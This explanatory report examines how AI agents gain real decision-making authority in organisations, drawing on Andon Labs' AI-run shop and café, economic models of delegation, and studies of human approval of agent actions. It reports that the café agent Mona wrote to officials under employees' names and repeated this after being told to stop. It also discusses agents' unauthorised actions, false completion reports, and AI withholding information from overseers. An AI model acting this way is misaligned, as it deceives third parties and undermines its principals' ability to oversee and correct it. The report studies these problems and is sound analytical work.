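# How autonomous AI agents shift authority and shape human behaviour in organisations and institutions

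## What does it mean for an AI agent to hold authority?

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over several steps, acting through tools such as an email account, a payment card or a company's own software. Companies and public bodies now use agents to approve requests, schedule staff, screen job applicants and negotiate with suppliers. This work involves some power to decide, so an organisation that delegates it to an agent may also hand over part of that power, even unintentionally. Economists, lawyers and organisational researchers study how far this happens and how it changes the behaviour of people who work with agents or under them.

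In April 2026 Andon Labs, a start-up that Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded in 2023, put AI agents in charge of two small businesses, a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm.

### Two businesses under an agent's management

The San Francisco shop, Andon Market, opened on 1 April, managed by an agent named Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and instructed Luna to set up a profitable shop there, with a budget of $100,000, a company payment card and a connection to the internet. Luna decided nearly everything else, including the brand, stock, prices, opening hours and muralist, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna also picked the staff. It advertised on Indeed and held about 20 interviews with its camera off, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem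 at AI-Run Stores* (2026). It offered some applicants work after a single call of five to 15 minutes, and turned down computer science students because they lacked retail experience.

Mona, the Stockholm agent, runs on Google's Gemini and took over its café on 18 April. AP (2026) reported that baristas brew and serve the coffee and Mona oversees almost everything else. Its tasks have included menu prices, hiring and the accounts (Business Today, 2026). Andon Labs also credits Mona with finding the suppliers and securing the permits, according to Euronews (2026). In each business, a lead agent does the work of a chief executive, while sub-agents handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics (Fortune, 2026).

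Mona and Luna both made many mistakes. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' own post on the first weeks, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the "Hall of Shame". Luna bought 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put the spare 999 on sale. The day after the opening, it lost the staff rota and had to email every employee to ask whether someone could come in.

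AP reported in May that the café had taken in a little over $5,700 and had less than $5,000 left of its starting budget, which UNB put at more than $21,000. Luna's balance also fell, from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months, according to a Time figure cited in The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US*.

Other errors affected people who had no part in the experiment. Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing office under the names of Andon Labs employees because it reasoned that officials would answer a human sooner. The lab told it to stop, but it did it again under a different employee's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Willison objected to the whole arrangement because the suppliers who received Mona's "EMERGENCY" emails and the police who had to deal with its sketch for a permit had never opted in.

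People kept several kinds of control. Andon Labs itself employs every worker, on guaranteed pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an agent's judgement alone. The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* reported that the lab's staff helped Luna with harder tasks such as permits. Petersson said they would step in over an illegal or unethical decision. A monitoring system compares Luna's behaviour with its standing instructions and alerts the lab when the agent breaks a rule.

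In Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Andon Labs' founders spoke of monitoring every interaction, which is feasible for two small premises. The lab had acknowledged a year earlier, in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), that such close monitoring depended on small scale. Its network of vending machines was then small enough for staff to check almost every customer interaction by hand.

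Almost all of this information comes from the company that runs the experiment and gains from the attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose for the shop except to market the start-up. This gives readers more reason to distrust the company's general claims about what agents can do than to distrust the conversation logs, which are mostly unflattering to its product.

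### Who dismissed the employee?

On 14 August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. The lab knew of no earlier case of an AI boss firing a human employee, but it called this one "a single event" in the post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). It is less clear than the announcement suggests who made the decision.

Someone at the lab asked Luna whether the store had rules for its employees. It had none, so Luna immediately wrote a handbook. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could bring a written warning, and further lateness could bring reduced hours or dismissal, according to the logs in Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human*. Luna then lost track of the handbook. When the employee announced another late start, Luna replied that this was no problem and asked them to drive safely.

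Eventually Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and proposed a documented verbal warning, because the file contained no earlier formal step. The staff member replied that several conversations about the lateness had already happened offline, and asked Luna to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna recommended parting ways only after this message. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The Indian Express reports that Petersson later conceded to Time that his colleague had asked "a leading question".

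Accounts differ on what Luna had done in the months before. The Free Press Journal, citing Business Insider, reports that Luna issued repeated warnings and arranged extra training, whereas Mint reports that Luna excused each incident. Luna's remark that no formal step was on file suggests any warnings were informal.

Petersson concluded that the agent was no more ruthless than a person, and that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. The logs support his conclusion in this one case. He was less optimistic about future agents because he thinks developers increasingly train models to follow goals ruthlessly.

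A principal is the person or body on whose behalf an agent, human or artificial, acts. Andon Labs is Luna's principal, and it is also the principal of any sub-agent to which a lead agent passes a task. Delegation means giving another party a task and some power to decide how to do it. Andon Labs delegated when it gave Luna the shop, a budget and a goal, and let Luna decide the rest.

Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, while real authority is effective control over decisions, whoever holds that right. Economists use the distinction to explain why bosses who have the final say often follow the advice of subordinates who know more.

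Andon Labs holds formal authority over everything in the shop, since it signed the lease, owns the money and employs the staff. Real authority varies from one decision to the next. Luna largely holds it over the stock, and Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) described Luna as in effect the chief executive. Luna also largely held it over hiring, since it screened the applicants and chose the people the lab then employed. In the dismissal, however, a staff member at Andon Labs steered the result, and others there could have stopped it. The firing is therefore a rather weak example of an agent's authority, and the excessive candle order is a better one.

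### Fixed rules, advice and agency

Organisations have long used software that acts without needing approval for each action. A program that reorders candles whenever ten remain is applying a decision made by the person who chose the number ten. An AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, so it makes decisions that nobody made in advance.

Had Andon Labs put Luna's attendance policy into an ordinary timekeeping program, the program would always have flagged a third unexcused late arrival within 30 days. Luna was able to treat each morning as a new case, and it did so for months while the handbook was out of its memory. The same discretion let it design a shop from a one-line instruction. Delegating to an agent is worthwhile because nobody has to specify every choice in advance, which means the agent makes the choices that were left open.

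A model that only advises leaves the last step to a person. If a shopkeeper asks a chatbot what to charge for a candle, she still has to change the price herself, whereas an agent with access to the till can change it for her. But access to tools does not settle who decides in practice. Luna had all its tools when it recommended the dismissal, yet in that exchange it acted as an adviser and was rather easily swayed. Conversely, a shopkeeper who copies every price from the chatbot without reading it keeps formal authority over her prices but has handed real authority to the chatbot.

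### Ability, permission and determination

People arguing about AI agents often confuse what an agent is able to do, what it is permitted to do and how much of the outcome it controls. Its abilities depend on the model and its tools, and its permissions depend on what the principal has allowed, but neither determines how much it controls.

Mona's emails to the licensing office show that an agent may be able to do something it is not permitted to do. Mona had an email account and could write a plausible letter in a colleague's name, and the lab's order to stop removed neither the account nor the ability. Luna's handling of the late employee shows that permission can also make no difference if the agent does not use it. *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's website under Luna's name, claims that the agent can "technically" fire staff, but for months it did not do so.

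The distinction also applies to the people in the shop. In June two doctors from a Boston hospital, John Torous and Jill Noorily, tried to buy mugs at Andon Market while Luna was offline. The employee on duty was able to take their cash but not authorised to, so the purchase took about two weeks of emails with Luna. Luna's absence determined the outcome because the shop had given nobody else the right to complete a sale.

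Permission is the easiest of these to write down, and some governance proposals would require each agent to have an authorisation profile listing what it may do. It is harder to find out what an agent determines. One test is to ask whether the result would have changed if the agent had produced something else, and whether it would have changed if the responsible person had wanted something else. For an order that nobody looked at until the boxes arrived, only the agent's output mattered. In the dismissal, Luna proposed a warning, but the staff member pressed for more, and the staff member's preference decided the result. The test gives no clear answer when a person approves a proposal unchanged, because they may have agreed with it or may not have been paying attention.

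Both sweeping claims about Luna fail this test. The Next Web concluded that every important decision had followed a human prompt. That is true of the dismissal, but the instruction to open a shop did not tell Luna which applicants to hire. Andon Market claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, but the only source for that count is Luna. Even if the count is right, it includes supplier emails and website updates as well as staff schedules. An employee told Pirate Wires that Luna, his supervisor, was "a damn near non-entity". Luna seems to have had wide control over what the shop sold but little over how people behaved in it.

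### How much authority agents hold now

Two closely watched businesses are a poor guide to how much authority agents hold in general. Agents elsewhere already take actions that affect strangers. The Next Web reported that one removed a person from a gym waiting list in Australia because the software interface allowed it. How much agents decide overall is harder to establish, because decisions are harder to count than firms that use agents. A survey's percentage of firms using agents would give a bank whose agents sort incoming mail the same weight as a retailer whose agents set prices. It also would not show whether a person checks what the agents do or could undo it in time.

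Counting the work that agents do, instead of the firms that use them, would come closer to measuring their authority. But an agent can do most of the work on a project while people choose the project, set its budget and decide whether to use the result. Its supervisors might also accept everything it proposes, which would give it more real authority than the word "supervision" suggests. The agent's share of the work would not show how often they overruled it.

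A direct measure of an agent's authority would record, for each decision in a sample, what the agent proposed, whether a person examined it, what that person changed and how much was at stake. A commenter on the forum Hacker News asked Andon Market for something similar: logs that separate human decisions from the agent's. Luna replied in a post with a count of dozens of decisions a day and a few examples from that week, including an order of tinned seafood.

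## How does the power to decide pass to an agent when no one signs it over?

An organisation can give an agent the right to decide, as Andon Labs did when it let Luna choose the stock for its shop. It can also lose control of a decision while keeping the right to make it. Economists explained how this happens between people long before AI agents existed, and much of their reasoning applies to agents too.

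### Real authority follows information

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a boss and a subordinate who must choose one of several projects. Neither knows at first what any project would bring. Both can put effort into finding out, and both may fail. Some projects are so bad that neither would want to choose at random. The subordinate's favourite usually suits the boss fairly well, though the boss might have preferred another.

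In Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss holds formal authority, so she can overrule any proposal. She picks her own favourite project if she knows what each one is worth. Otherwise, her best option is to accept the subordinate's proposal, because a project chosen blindly could be far worse and choosing none would earn nothing. They call this rubber-stamping, and in their terms it gives the subordinate real authority.

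When the subordinate is more capable, the boss gains less by investigating projects herself, so she puts less effort into it. Suppose her best project is worth 100 to her and the subordinate's favourite is worth 80 on average. If the subordinate finds a project half the time, the boss can expect 40 without investigating, so knowing the payoffs herself would add 60. If the subordinate finds one 95% of the time, the boss can expect 76, and knowing the payoffs herself would add only 24.

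A manager who has read three supplier offers, working with an AI agent that has read 400, is in the same position as the boss in Aghion and Tirole's model. The comparison is weaker on motives, since their subordinate cares about things like his career and perks. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) suggests replacing these rival interests with dispositions the AI agent has inherited or developed that differ from what its boss wants. The arithmetic stays the same because it depends on how well the agent's choice suits the boss, not on why the two differ.

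### Overload, urgency and other causes

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss divides her attention among all her subordinates, so each additional one makes it harder for her to look into any single proposal. Only the fixed cost of employing people stops her from adding subordinates indefinitely. An AI agent may cost very little to add, so one manager could end up answering for far more agents than she could have had staff. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls it crucial to establish how many agents one expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) used "real machine authority" for what happens when human judgement gets worse as it has to cover more situations.

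Overload also has a benefit in Aghion and Tirole's model. People put less effort into finding good projects when they expect their boss to interfere, so a well-run firm always overloads its managers a little to limit interference. But an AI agent does not try harder when its manager is too busy to overrule it, so the firm loses control without gaining initiative.

Urgency has a similar effect. In one version of the model, the boss can start investigating only when a proposal arrives, and each day she spends on it costs a day's profit. If the opportunity will soon expire, she investigates briefly, or not at all if she trusts the subordinate enough. When an agent takes minutes to finish a task that a person would need an hour to check, the check causes most of the delay. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, one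 of whom said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless".

Aghion and Tirole also list lenient rules among the causes, without modelling them separately. The closest thing in their paper is what they call contingent delegation, in which a subordinate acts without prior approval and the boss can stop the work later at some loss. She will stop it only if the mistake would cause a larger loss, so smaller mistakes stand. A spending limit below which an agent needs no approval works in much the same way. If the agent buys a box of unwanted candles within the limit, a manager may keep them because returning them is more trouble than they are worth.

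In the 1997 paper, reputation means the boss's reputation for staying out of minor matters. She sometimes lets a second-best project through so that later subordinates will trust her to leave them alone. That reason doesn't apply to an AI agent. With agents, the reputation that changes behaviour is the agent's track record. One user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed checked an AI system's work at first, then decided to "offload this" once it seemed to be doing well.

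A track record can mislead, however. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) warns that results recorded after correction reflect both the agent's competence and the diligence of whoever corrected it. Suppose a clerk fixes one in ten of an agent's invoices before they go out. A new manager who sees only the final, correct invoices may decide that the clerk is unnecessary. The paper therefore recommends granting authority based on results recorded before correction.

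Better measurement of performance can also reduce supervision. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss can pay for results, which brings the subordinate's choices closer to hers and gives her less reason to monitor them. They cite General Electric in the 1980s, whose head office ran its mature businesses through budgets and bonuses and gave them little attention. Seeing an AI agent's high success rate could reassure a manager just as much, even though a bonus wouldn't motivate the agent.

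When several bosses share the profit from a project, each has less reason to investigate it and can hope that another will. This lowers supervision overall, unless investigating gets much harder the more of it one person does, in which case several part-time checkers may discover more than one full-time checker would. Bosses with conflicting aims might check more carefully, or a subordinate might play them off against each other. If one purchasing agent serves the sales, finance and legal departments, the simplest risk is that each department assumes another has read the contract.

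### Control of the menu

All these causes leave a manager knowing too little about the proposal in front of her. An agent can also determine which proposals reach her.

Suppose 200 people apply for a job and an agent passes 30 of them to a recruiter. She can choose freely among the 30, but however carefully she reads their files, the agent has already excluded the other 170. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to this kind of situation. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority even if managers still sign everything. Managers let this happen for sensible reasons, since they want help sorting incoming cases, thinking of alternatives and summarising long documents.

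For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters in late 2025 and found that they overwhelmingly felt in control of hiring. Yet AI tools wrote many of their job descriptions, interview questions and scoring rubrics, and summarised the interviews. One recruiter said his firm did not use AI for "real decisions", but it used Google's Gemini to draft its questions and rubrics and changed the drafts little. Another said she could "almost blindly" advance the 15% of applicants whom an AI agent had approved. A third passed AI summaries to hiring managers and said people very rarely went back to the transcripts.

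Surati and colleagues call the AI an "invisible architect" of these decisions. Their evidence comes from recruiters' recollections, and they did not compare the people hired with those the same recruiters would have hired without it. The interviews therefore show where AI could influence hiring, but not how often it changed who was hired.

Defaults affect choices in a different way, by changing what a person looks for. Agrawal and colleagues model a choice between a safe action and a risky one. In their radiology example, the safe action is an invasive procedure to identify a mass, and the risky one is to wait for more symptoms. Without a good prediction, the doctor performs the procedure unless she finds a reason to wait. If a machine predicts that waiting is fine, waiting becomes the default, and her judgement matters only if she finds a reason against it. She makes the final decision in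 both cases. But if she is short of time and finds no reason to depart from the default, the patient gets the procedure in the first case and waits in the second.

Letting AI influence which options people choose from can also improve the decision. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments at a recruitment platform. One randomly varied whether recruiters saw a report from an AI-run interview, and the other made the AI interview a required step in live hiring. Human interviewers then passed or failed the shortlisted candidates without knowing how each had been selected. Candidates shortlisted with the AI information passed 17.5 to 20 percentage points more often than those shortlisted from résumés alone. The estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 8.5 and 11.8 points, so the true gains could be much smaller.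 Still, a firm that saw such results would have a good reason to let AI influence its shortlists, which would shift some real authority to the AI.

### A worked example

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to a firm that has both a human employee and an AI. With the adapted model, one can calculate how much real authority moves while the formal right to decide stays where it is.

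Two projects are worth considering. The firm's favourite brings the firm B and the employee βb. The employee's favourite brings the employee b and the firm αB. The numbers α and β, each above 0 and at most 1, measure how well each side's favourite suits the other. A third project would badly hurt both, and doing nothing brings both zero. Nobody can tell the projects apart without learning their payoffs.

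The firm first gives the right to decide to either the employee or the AI. The employee then chooses how much effort to put in, and learns the payoffs with probability e at a personal cost of g(e). The AI learns them with probability E at no extra cost, and it always favours the firm's preferred project. The one without the right to decide reports what it has learned, and the other decides.

If the employee holds the right, he picks his own favourite whenever he knows the payoffs. If he does not know them but the AI does, he follows its recommendation. The expected payoffs are:

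- Firm: eαB + (1 − e)EB
- Employee: eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e)

An employee who learns the payoffs gains b but gives up the Eβb that he could have expected from the AI's recommendation. He therefore increases his effort until its marginal cost, g′(e), equals the net gain, (1 − Eβ)b.

If the AI holds the right, it picks the firm's favourite whenever it knows the payoffs. The employee's knowledge matters only when the AI has failed to learn them:

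- Firm: EB + (1 − E)eαB
- Employee: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e)

He now works up to the point where g′(e) equals (1 − E)b. Since β is at most 1, he never works harder under the AI's authority than under his own. His effort falls under both arrangements as the AI improves, which Athey and colleagues compare to falling "asleep at the wheel".

For example, suppose B = b = 1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.6, and effort e lowers the employee's payoff by e²/2. His effort is then 1 − 0.6E if he decides and 1 − E if the AI decides. The second and third columns below assume that the employee has the right to decide.

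| AI's chance of knowing the payoffs (E) | Employee's effort (e) | Cases settled by the AI's recommendation | Firm's payoff if the employee decides | Firm's payoff if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 5% | 0.792 | 0.741 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 15% | 0.780 | 0.725 |
| 0.8 | 0.52 | 38% | 0.852 | 0.836 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 49% | 0.900 | 0.909 |

As E rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the employee's effort falls from 0.82 to 0.52, and the share of cases that the AI's recommendation settles rises from about 5% to 38%, even though the firm has not changed anyone's rights. If the employee had kept his effort at 0.82, the AI's share would have reached only 14%, so most of the shift comes from the employee's reduced effort.

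The firm gains from handing over the formal right to decide only if E exceeds about 0.87. Just below that point, the firm should still leave the employee in charge, even though the AI already decides about 45% of cases. The threshold depends heavily on how well the employee's preferred option suits the firm, and falls to 0.6 if α is 0.8 instead of 0.9.

The working paper also gives a shorter condition for this family of cost functions, but it inverts the ratio of the two effort levels and has the wrong exponent. With quadratic costs, that condition would put the AI in charge however unreliable it was. The threshold of 0.87 comes directly from the payoffs, not from this condition.

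In the same example, the firm would earn 0.9 with no AI at all, which is more than it earns with any AI whose E is below about 0.89. With a mediocre AI, the firm loses more from the employee's reduced effort than it gains from the AI's knowledge. The quadratic cost exaggerates this effect because it lets an employee without an AI learn the payoffs with certainty, which the paper's general assumptions rule out. But Athey and colleagues also find, in general terms, that a firm may do better with a less reliable AI than the best one available, or even with one whose recommendations the employee dislikes, because either would keep him alert.

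Some experimental evidence supports the model's account of effort. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell’Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés with help from AI of differing quality. According to Big Think, those with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé and performed worse than those with the weaker one.

### What the model leaves out

The employee in the model knows exactly how good the AI is, but a real employee may not. If E is 0.5 but he believes it is 0.8, he makes the effort suited to 0.8, and the AI's recommendation settles 24% of cases instead of 15%. Overconfidence in an AI can thus transfer authority to it even when its abilities have not improved.

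He also follows the AI whenever he has no knowledge of his own, whereas real people sometimes refuse. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment on how concern for one's image affects the use of AI advice. Participants in the treatment group followed the AI 4.5 percentage points less often. They knew its recommendations were 85% accurate, but replaced them with their own answers, which were right only about a quarter of the time. People can keep real authority out of pride, which may make their decisions worse.

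Athey and colleagues allow for an AI that makes mistakes or has a bias, but their largest omission is an AI that works against the firm to get its way. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) considered what happens if an AI's programmed goal differs from what people want. They start from Aghion and Tirole's result that a boss can use her formal authority only if she has the information to do so. An AI with a conflicting goal might therefore have a reason to withhold that information.

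Human subordinates in Aghion and Tirole's model also share what they know only if they expect to gain more from an informed boss than from getting their own way. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield called their application to highly strategic AI speculative, since nobody knew whether such systems would exist or how they would develop. If they did exist, a manager could lose real authority even if she had time to investigate, because her evidence would come from the agent.

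In 2026, agents also took actions their principals had not authorised. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes that wider authority gives an agent more opportunities to act in ways its users don't expect.

### Why decisions are hard to take back

A firm can withdraw an agent's formal authority with a single instruction. To recover real authority, it also needs people with the time and knowledge to decide, and competition can leave them without the time.

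The recruiters who spoke to Surati and colleagues described several pressures to use AI. One had a corporate goal to use more of it in the coming year. Another expected any company that did not use it to "die". Recruiters also believed that job seekers were using AI to send out large numbers of applications, many for unsuitable jobs, and the recruiters used AI filters to cope. A firm that went back to reading every application by hand would still receive just as many, while its rivals kept their filters.

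Such pressure can keep an arrangement in place even if it benefits nobody much. The same recruiters reported only marginal gains in efficiency. But all of them had used generative AI in hiring, so the study cannot show how many firms have resisted the pressure or given up the tools without harm.

Loss of skill makes a reversal even harder. The model of Athey and colleagues covers a single decision, so the employee's ability never changes. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) uses a model in which a worker learns by doing the task and moves up or down between skill levels.

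If E is 0.8 in the earlier example and years of relying on the AI raise the employee's cost of effort by 50%, the AI's recommendation would settle 52% of cases instead of 38%. Before the loss of skill, removing the AI would have raised the firm's payoff from 0.85 to 0.90. Afterwards, removing it would cut the payoff from 0.83 to 0.60, so the firm would be right to keep the AI even though it should never have introduced it.

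Researchers still disagree about whether people lose skills in this way outside a model. The best-known field evidence is a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of experienced doctors performing colonoscopies before and after their clinics introduced AI assistance. When working without AI, the doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of procedures before the introduction and 22.4% after it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out the objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the study covered only 19 doctors. The number of adenomas found per procedure also did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

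Randomised experiments give firmer evidence about learning, though over short periods. In a 2026 study by Shen and Tamkin, programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library than those without it (*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, 2026). The study had 52 participants (*Brainrot*, 2026). *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also describes experiments in mathematics and reading in which people, after briefly using AI, gave up sooner and performed worse when working without it. It cautions that none of these results establishes a lasting loss of skill.

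How people use AI help may matter more than whether they have it. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants asked a simulated assistant for help more often when asking cost them less. Those who asked did worse once the assistant was gone. People who find puzzles difficult are probably more likely to ask, which could explain part of the gap. But skill was more closely associated with how much participants kept reasoning independently than with how often they asked.

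Workers also notice their own skills declining. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". Some recruiters studied by Surati and colleagues instead reported gaining knowledge, for example by asking AI to explain the technical jobs they were trying to fill.

*AI as Teammate* (2026), which concerns medical training, is more hopeful. Assessments that a person used to pass reveal a lost skill, and in principle the person can simply start practising again. A hospital could reserve some procedures for doctors working without AI, and a firm could have recruiters read a sample of applications unaided. Both measures would take extra time, which competition makes scarce.

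Renewed practice also works only if the person once had the skill. Surati and colleagues found the problem particularly severe among junior recruiters, some of whom may never have learned to assess an applicant without AI. If their firm wanted people to make those decisions again, it would have to teach these recruiters from the beginning, and it would need someone who still had the skill to teach them.

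## Does requiring human approval keep the decision with people?

Many organisations try to keep control of an AI agent by requiring a person to approve each step before the agent takes it. That person keeps formal authority because she can refuse, but she keeps real authority only if she would notice a step she should refuse.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without the scrutiny it needs, makes an approver less likely to notice mistakes. A doctor shows it when she accepts a computer's wrong diagnosis or overlooks a tumour because the computer raised no alarm. Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person has to approve more actions. Fatigue builds up over the day, but automation bias can affect even the first request. Sending people fewer requests should therefore reduce fatigue, but it may not reduce the bias.

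Some inattention is reasonable. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and reading each request properly takes 30 seconds. A software developer would have to read for more than eight hours, on average, to find one dangerous request. If the damage would take an hour to repair, she saves time by approving everything unread. Similarly, the boss in Aghion and Tirole's model investigates less when her subordinate's proposals are usually good. Reading is worth the time if the developer would otherwise lose a customer database, but she can't tell in advance which kind of damage to expect.

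### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, has a manual setting in which it shows the user a command and waits for permission to run it. Users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful reader would approve too, so the 97% doesn't prove that users were careless. The 39% may also reflect concerns other than danger, since a user may reject a plan because she wants a simpler design. Still, the contrast suggests that people use their authority more when they can judge what they are approving. A plan sets out what the agent intends to do while it is still easy to change, whereas a single command arrives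 in the middle of the work, and its effect may depend on files that the user has never opened.

Many users had also reduced the number of approval requests they received. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without their approval. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. An employer who assumed that developers were approving every command could easily have been wrong.

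### The planted command

To test whether people refuse dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the request did no harm.

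Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Fatigue could explain that difference, but about 83% approved the command even early in a session, so shorter sessions would have solved only a small part of the problem.

Anthropic ran the same commands through an automated check, which blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped six that the check had allowed, so requiring both approvals would have blocked 943, hardly more than the check alone.

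Anthropic ran this study in support of a change to its own product, and it had a commercial reason to welcome the result. It reports that team and enterprise customers who adopted the automated check submit about 25% more code changes. The testers worked in an unfamiliar environment with no data of their own to lose, and might have assumed that nothing there could do real damage. A developer with access to her company's live systems may read more carefully. But people who know that someone is evaluating them may also be more careful than usual. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the command appeared, so testers with long sessions may simply have differed from the others.

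The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can miss an obvious danger in a stream of routine requests, but weak evidence of how often developers do so at work. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own settings, so some of this gap may come from differences in their tasks or habits.

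On 14 August, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users still have the right to decide on each command, because they can switch back to manual approval, but those who keep the default have largely stopped using that right. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

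### Interrupting instead of approving

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people's supervision of the same agent changes with experience. New users gave the agent full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the work the agent does before handing back to the user.

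Anthropic concluded that people were still supervising the agent but were changing how they did it. New users who approve each step have little need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next request. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, and the later experiment partly supports it. If approving single commands catches few dangers, people lose little protection when they stop doing it. But the number of interruptions doesn't show whether users catch the errors that matter. The Decoder reports that 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

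Serious errors may also be the hardest to notice. The 73 experienced users surveyed for *Babysitting AI Agents* rated the most severe kinds of failure as the least noticeable. A developer can see that an agent has been stuck for ten minutes, but she may have no reason to doubt a false report that it has finished a task. These were users' own judgements, and people cannot report failures they never noticed.

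Growing trust may not be the only reason for the rise in automatic approval. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, notes that manual approval was the default at the time. Some users may have changed the setting to suit their preferences as they got to know the product. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

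The agent sometimes stops to ask a question, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of these pauses and asked for approval in 11%. Such questions can involve a person at a useful moment, but the agent still decides which choices the person hears about.

### Overriding advice in medicine, hiring and lending

Outside software, researchers have tested human review by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Experience helped considerably, but accuracy among the most experienced still fell from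 82% to 46%.

Radiologists can also give AI predictions too little weight, as Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The predictions did not improve diagnoses on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists. A hospital that treated overrides as proof of independent judgement would have counted many of the resulting mistakes as successes.

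In hiring, a reviewer may pass on an AI system's bias without noticing it. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 online participants to choose job applicants using simulated AI recommendations, some of which favoured applicants of a particular race. Without AI advice, participants chose white and non-white applicants at similar rates. When the recommendations were severely biased, participants followed them up to 90% of the time. Professional recruiters might have resisted more than these participants did, but the participants also had no manager urging them to work faster, which might have made them resist less.

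*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports similar results for lending. Participants predicted whether borrowers would repay their loans, with or without an algorithm's estimate. The estimate improved their predictions, but they still did worse than the algorithm alone. They were poor at judging when the algorithm was reliable, so they could not limit their overrides to cases where it was wrong.

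None of these experiments shows that people should always defer. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the radiologists would have done better to ignore the wrong suggestions. Reviewers lacked a way to tell good advice from bad, and having the final say did not give them one.

### Who decided at UnitedHealth?

People in the experiments were free to reject the advice, but a lawsuit in Minnesota concerns employees who allegedly had to follow a software tool's predictions. UnitedHealth, one of the largest American health insurers, sells Medicare Advantage plans, through which private companies provide publicly funded insurance, mainly to older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth has used the tool, nH Predict, to estimate how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital, by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others. nH Predict is not an AI agent,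 because it makes predictions but takes no actions. But an employee who had to follow its predictions would have no more real authority than one who approved everything an agent proposed.

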